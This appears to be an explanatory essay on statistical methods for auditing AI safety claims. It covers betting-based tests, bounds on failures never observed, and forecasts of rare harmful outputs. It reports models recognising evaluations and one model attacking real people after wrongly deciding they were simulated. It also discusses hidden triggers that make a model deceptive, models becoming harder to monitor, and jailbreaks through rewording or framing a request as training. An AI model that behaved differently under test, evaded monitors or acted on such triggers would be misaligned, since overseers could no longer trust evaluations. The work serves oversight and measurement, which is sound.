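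Most frontier models don't have public weights, but an auditor can save answers from the version they evaluated and later compare them with answers from the public service. This would check, with little effort, for the kind of changes that damaged coverage in Doula and Mühlhäuser's experiments.

A provider that recognises the auditor's prompts could still send them to the right model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. *Trust from afar* investigates such switching with GPT-2 and finds that the choice of prompts matters more than the type of modification. For example, no ordinary set of prompts exposed one hidden behaviour, but a single prompt designed to trigger it did. The paper concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out switching, and proposes a cryptographic proof that ties each answer to a particular model. Such proofs require a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite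 a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier.

### Looking at the results during the audit

Auditors rarely fix every test in advance. They look at the model's answers, follow up on weaknesses, and stop when they have seen enough. The stated error rates of ordinary significance tests don't hold under this procedure. If an auditor tests a true claim at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit.

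*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses tests based on betting instead. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses at least 90% of harmful requests of every common type. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim before each request. One suitable bet multiplies the money by 4 if the model complies and by 2/3 if it refuses. If the true refusal rate is exactly 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. If the rate is higher, the auditor loses money on average.

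By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor continues. If the model complies with four of the first ten requests, the auditor has 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶ = $22.47 and can reject the claim at the 5% level. The auditor may use all earlier answers to choose the next type of request and the size of the next bet, but must draw the request at random from that type. An auditor who hand-picks the hardest examples may find a real weakness that affects fewer users than the claim covers.

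Showing that a system passes an audit is harder than showing that it fails. Zhou and colleagues give the auditor a budget, such as 40 tests, to find a type of input on which the system's success rate is below the threshold. After that, they bet against the hypothesis that the auditor has found one, and the system passes if it keeps succeeding. They prove that no valid test can reliably pass a system before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a weakness. A pass is also weak evidence about the whole system unless the auditor's search would eventually find any type of input that falls below the threshold.

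One test used 448 science questions and simulated results in which a model did badly at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only about 15 to 25 questions to prove it. Auditors who followed a fixed plan frequently passed the flawed model, and those who learned from earlier answers found the weakness more often.

They also audited a system that extracts social information from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Without being told the categories, the adaptive auditor concentrated on those with low agreement. Both experiments used automated auditors, so they did not test whether human auditors would choose tests equally well.

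Betting also gives confidence intervals that remain valid however often the analyst checks the results. For each possible value of a score, the analyst runs one bet that the true value is higher and another that it is lower. For a 95% interval, the analyst discards a value once either bet reaches $40. *CELEUS* (2026) uses such intervals to estimate a score on a full benchmark from a growing sample of its questions, and *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses them while auditors check labels. With these intervals an auditor can stop early, but they don't account for differences between the test and deployment.

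### When the model recognises the test

Reweighting can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model complies with 1% of every type of harmful request during testing and 10% of the same requests in ordinary use. Any weighted average of the test results is still 1%. Treating the signs of a test, such as an artificial-looking file system, as part of the input doesn't help if every test has them and ordinary use has none, because the two sets of inputs then don't overlap.

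In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An auditor therefore can't assume that the model believed it was in ordinary use. At that rate, a test of 500 cases would include only 20 in which the model didn't raise the possibility, too few to say much about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

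The figure doesn't show that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it and still act as it otherwise would. Auditors also need to compare the figure with the rate in ordinary use. If the model raised the same possibility in 90% of real sessions, its suspicion would do little to distinguish tests from deployment.

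Anthropic's own measure is more closely tied to behaviour. It scores transcripts out of 10 for awareness of being tested, and a 6 means that a judge, using readings of the model's internal state, linked that awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts in an automated audit scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Comparing transcripts with high and low scores wouldn't answer this, because strange scenarios may provoke both suspicion and bad behaviour.

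A model can also be wrong about being in a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

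Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in such tests because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

A paired experiment could help separate them. Suppose an auditor runs 300 requests twice, once in the usual test environment and once in a copy of a real session, in random order. On nine requests the model misbehaves only in the copied session, and on one it misbehaves only in the test environment. If the environment made no difference, the misbehavior on each of these ten requests would be equally likely to occur in either environment, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This is again a test of exchangeability, since the hypothesis is that swapping the labels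 "test" and "real session" changes nothing.

Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model might have recognised both versions as tests. The auditor would need to measure how strongly the model suspected a test in each version, and the experiment helps only if the copied sessions reduce that suspicion.

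## Bounding failures that were never observed

Safety tests often end without a failure, and most of the diagnostics described so far are then uninformative. Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test. The failure rate is zero whichever request the auditor leaves out, so the jackknife standard error is zero and no request is influential. But a model that complied with 1 in 1,000 such requests would also refuse all 300 about 74% of the time.

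An auditor can still work out which failure rates the result makes implausible. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

- (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, and ln 0.05 is nearly −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for interpreting reports of operations without complications, provided n is above 30.

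| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

If the 300 trials were ten variants each of 30 scenarios, and all variants of a scenario always gave the same result, the first row would apply. Because no trial failed, the auditor can't tell from these results how alike the variants are, and has to judge that from other tests or assume that variants of a scenario always give the same result. The bound also assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of them, the bound for 300 trials doubles to 2%.

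The bound is only an upper limit on the failure rate, which could be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds gives an even more pessimistic result. For example, suppose a model is tested 300 times for each of ten kinds of failure and never fails. The 95% bound for each kind is about 1%, so adding the ten bounds gives 10%. But if the ten rates really added up to 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in any of the tests would be about 1 in 10 trillion. The 95% bound on the sum is also about 1%.

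### Ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI auditors did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

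They assumed that failures occur at a constant rate and that an observer initially considers all rates equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is then:

- t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first see a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. Better statistics can't make up for the missing evidence.

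Developers can run many copies of a language model at once, so 3 million short prompts may be affordable, but 3 million agentic tasks at $100 each would cost $300 million. If the developer then changes the model to fix a failure, the earlier trials will have tested a different model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures would give confidence that it hasn't.

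A system can be designed so that no single component has to be that reliable. Under British nuclear industry guidelines at the time, safety-critical software could never be credited with a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, so operators also needed separate safety mechanisms. The AI equivalent is a filter or monitor around the model. Suppose the model complies with 1% of harmful requests and the filter misses 1%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.01% of requests. But if all the errors come from the same 2% of requests, and the model and filter each fail independently on half of those, both fail on 0.5% of requests, 50 times as many. Littlewood and Strigini likewise doubt that separately written programs fail independently, because an input that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other.

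### What prior evidence can add

An auditor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and a Bayesian analysis can include that knowledge as a prior. Littlewood and Strigini show how much of the final confidence then comes from the prior. In one of their examples, a system is required to have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failure. An observer who concludes that the system meets the requirement must have put that chance at about 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

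A developer's record with earlier models is limited evidence about its next one. If all n previous models met a requirement, and an observer initially considered every success rate equally likely, the probability that the next model meets it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, this is about 86%. This estimate assumes that someone established that all five models met the requirement, and that the sixth is similar to them.

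Choosing a supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid the problem. With 300 clean trials, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an upper bound of 1% and an average estimate of 0.33%. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.64% and 0.17%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a prior based on what is known instead, because neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when there are no failures.

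In an audit, the most useful prior evidence is probably a test of the previous model. Suppose that model passed all 1,000 similar requests, and the new model passed all 300 of its own. If the auditor counts the earlier trials in full, there are 1,300 clean trials and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.23%. If each earlier trial counts for a tenth of a new one, the total is equivalent to 400 trials and the bound is 0.75%. The auditor can't tell from the 300 new results which weight is right, so the report should give both bounds.

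### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A refusal looks the same whether the model had a one in ten or a one in a billion chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, recover this lost information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries:

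1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate S, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit the line ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

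(The paper prints a minus sign before b in the last step, but the line in step 3 requires a plus.)

With this formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. If the riskiest 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, that factor is 0.75. The forecast is then 10^−4.5 (0.003%) for 10,000 queries and 10^−3.4 (0.04%) for 100,000.

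Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used samples of up to 1,000 to forecast the results for much larger samples. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline assumes all the scores follow a bell curve.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Baseline |
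|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50. For the riskiest query, the average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 evaluation queries to about 20 with 1,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline.

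Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they missed other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term. Sometimes the evaluation set had no query that worked more than half the time but a larger set did, and the forecasts predicted this in 75% of cases.

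These errors are too large for an auditor to certify a failure rate, but a developer could still use a forecast within a factor of 20 to see that failures will appear later even though the test found none. Because the line is fitted to ten points, an auditor should refit it leaving out one point at a time and report how much the forecast changes.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Another line of research tries to estimate very small probabilities directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small model, of one to four layers, produce a particular word, when the probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One family of methods searches for inputs that produce the word, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. The other extrapolates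 from the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs to activations that would produce the word. The search-based methods gave more accurate estimates.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, moved to whole answers and larger models. They hold the request fixed and ask how often the model gives a harmful answer to it. Their method, importance sampling, draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which they make by adding a "harmful" direction to its activations. If P(x) is the probability that the real model writes answer x, and U(x) the probability that the unsafe one does, the estimate from k answers is:

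- (1/k) × the sum of P(x)/U(x) over the harmful answers

Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the real model is on average 0.0002 times as likely to write them. The estimated rate of harmful answers from the real model is then 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the real model would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. Angell and colleagues matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If the real model can be harmful in a way that the unsafe version hardly ever is, the sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low, with no warning.

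Their results also show that one harmless answer is weak evidence that a model will never comply with a request. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times. Rewording mattered even more. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but for the riskiest of 25 ordinary paraphrases it was 28%.

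They then used some of the paraphrases to forecast the worst risk among the others, with good results. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups. Forecasting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a version that has lost its ability to refuse. They measure compliance at blends where it is common and extrapolate to the original model. If compliance falls from 10% to 1% to 0.1% as the original model's share rises from 50% to 60% to 70%, the forecast at 100% is one in a million. The 30-fold reduction in rollouts is for distinguishing prompts that succeed at least once in 100,000 attempts from prompts that never do, which is easier than estimating the rate accurately. The trend, a straight line on a log scale, was found by experiment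 on one small model and may not hold elsewhere.

All these methods have characteristic errors. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches for inputs that produce the rarest outputs often fail and return an estimate of exactly zero, while the strongest method based on activations tends to overestimate. Their alternative divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million. This method was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the activation-based method could do better, so an auditor of catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer it. Like Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu tested only small models.

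### Hidden triggers and determined attackers

Extrapolation works only if the common and rare cases follow the same smooth trend. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No ordinary query would have a raised elicitation probability, so a line through the ten riskiest would not reveal the danger. Hilton argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for such cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the organisation's current aim of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can, but this is still a research programme rather than a tool auditors can use.

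Attackers also break the trend, because they don't draw their queries at random. An attacker who tries all 25 paraphrases of the xenophobia request and keeps the best one gets a 28% success rate, whatever the average is. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers, and assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. The rule of three also depends on both assumptions.

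### Red-team rates and deployment rates

Red-teamers search for failures, so their success rate depends on their skill and persistence as well as on the model. Suppose they get a harmful answer from 30 of 100 carefully designed prompts. If one in 100,000 real requests resembles those prompts and 30% of those succeed, users will get about three harmful answers per million requests. If someone publishes a working prompt and one in 1,000 requests then uses it, the same success rate would produce about 300 per million.

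For the same reason, 300 failed attacks don't give a 1% bound on the failure rate in use. They may be better evidence about ordinary users than 300 random requests would be, since ordinary users don't try as hard to make the model fail, but they are weak evidence about what a more skilful attacker could do.

To predict how often a model will fail in deployment, developers need inputs that resemble deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, generates a new model's answers in realistic conversations and counts the failures. In tests on four GPT-5-series releases, this method predicted misbehaviour better than production data selected for being adversarial. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered its predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in advance.

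Outsiders can attempt something similar with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. OpenAI found that 95% of the predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in production, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. If a failure never appears in the simulation, the upper bound on its rate still comes from the rule of three.

### Reading a safety report

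Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. If the requests were independent, the 95% upper bound on the model's compliance rate is 2%, and this bound applies only to requests like those. In a conversation of several turns, outside testers later got the same model to write working attack code for industrial control systems by presenting the task as training.

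OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra had received no flags, the upper bound on its flag rate would have been about 1 in 18,000. Because it did receive some, readers need the number of flags for each model to judge the reduction. A fall from 100 flags to 50 would be strong evidence of a difference, while a fall from four to two could easily be chance.

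The reader also needs to know how many failures the monitor missed. OpenAI's system card states that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags while misbehaving just as often. An auditor could estimate the real percentages by planting known examples of misbehaviour in each model's transcripts.

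Other reports give no number. A 2026 risk report from Anthropic rates the overall risk from one model as "very low", but higher than for earlier models. This rating draws on monitoring and security controls as well as tests, and it may well be fair, but readers can't convert it into a failure rate or check it against a number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini's argument implies that most of the confidence behind such a rating must come from beliefs the assessors held before testing, so the report should state those beliefs and the evidence for them.
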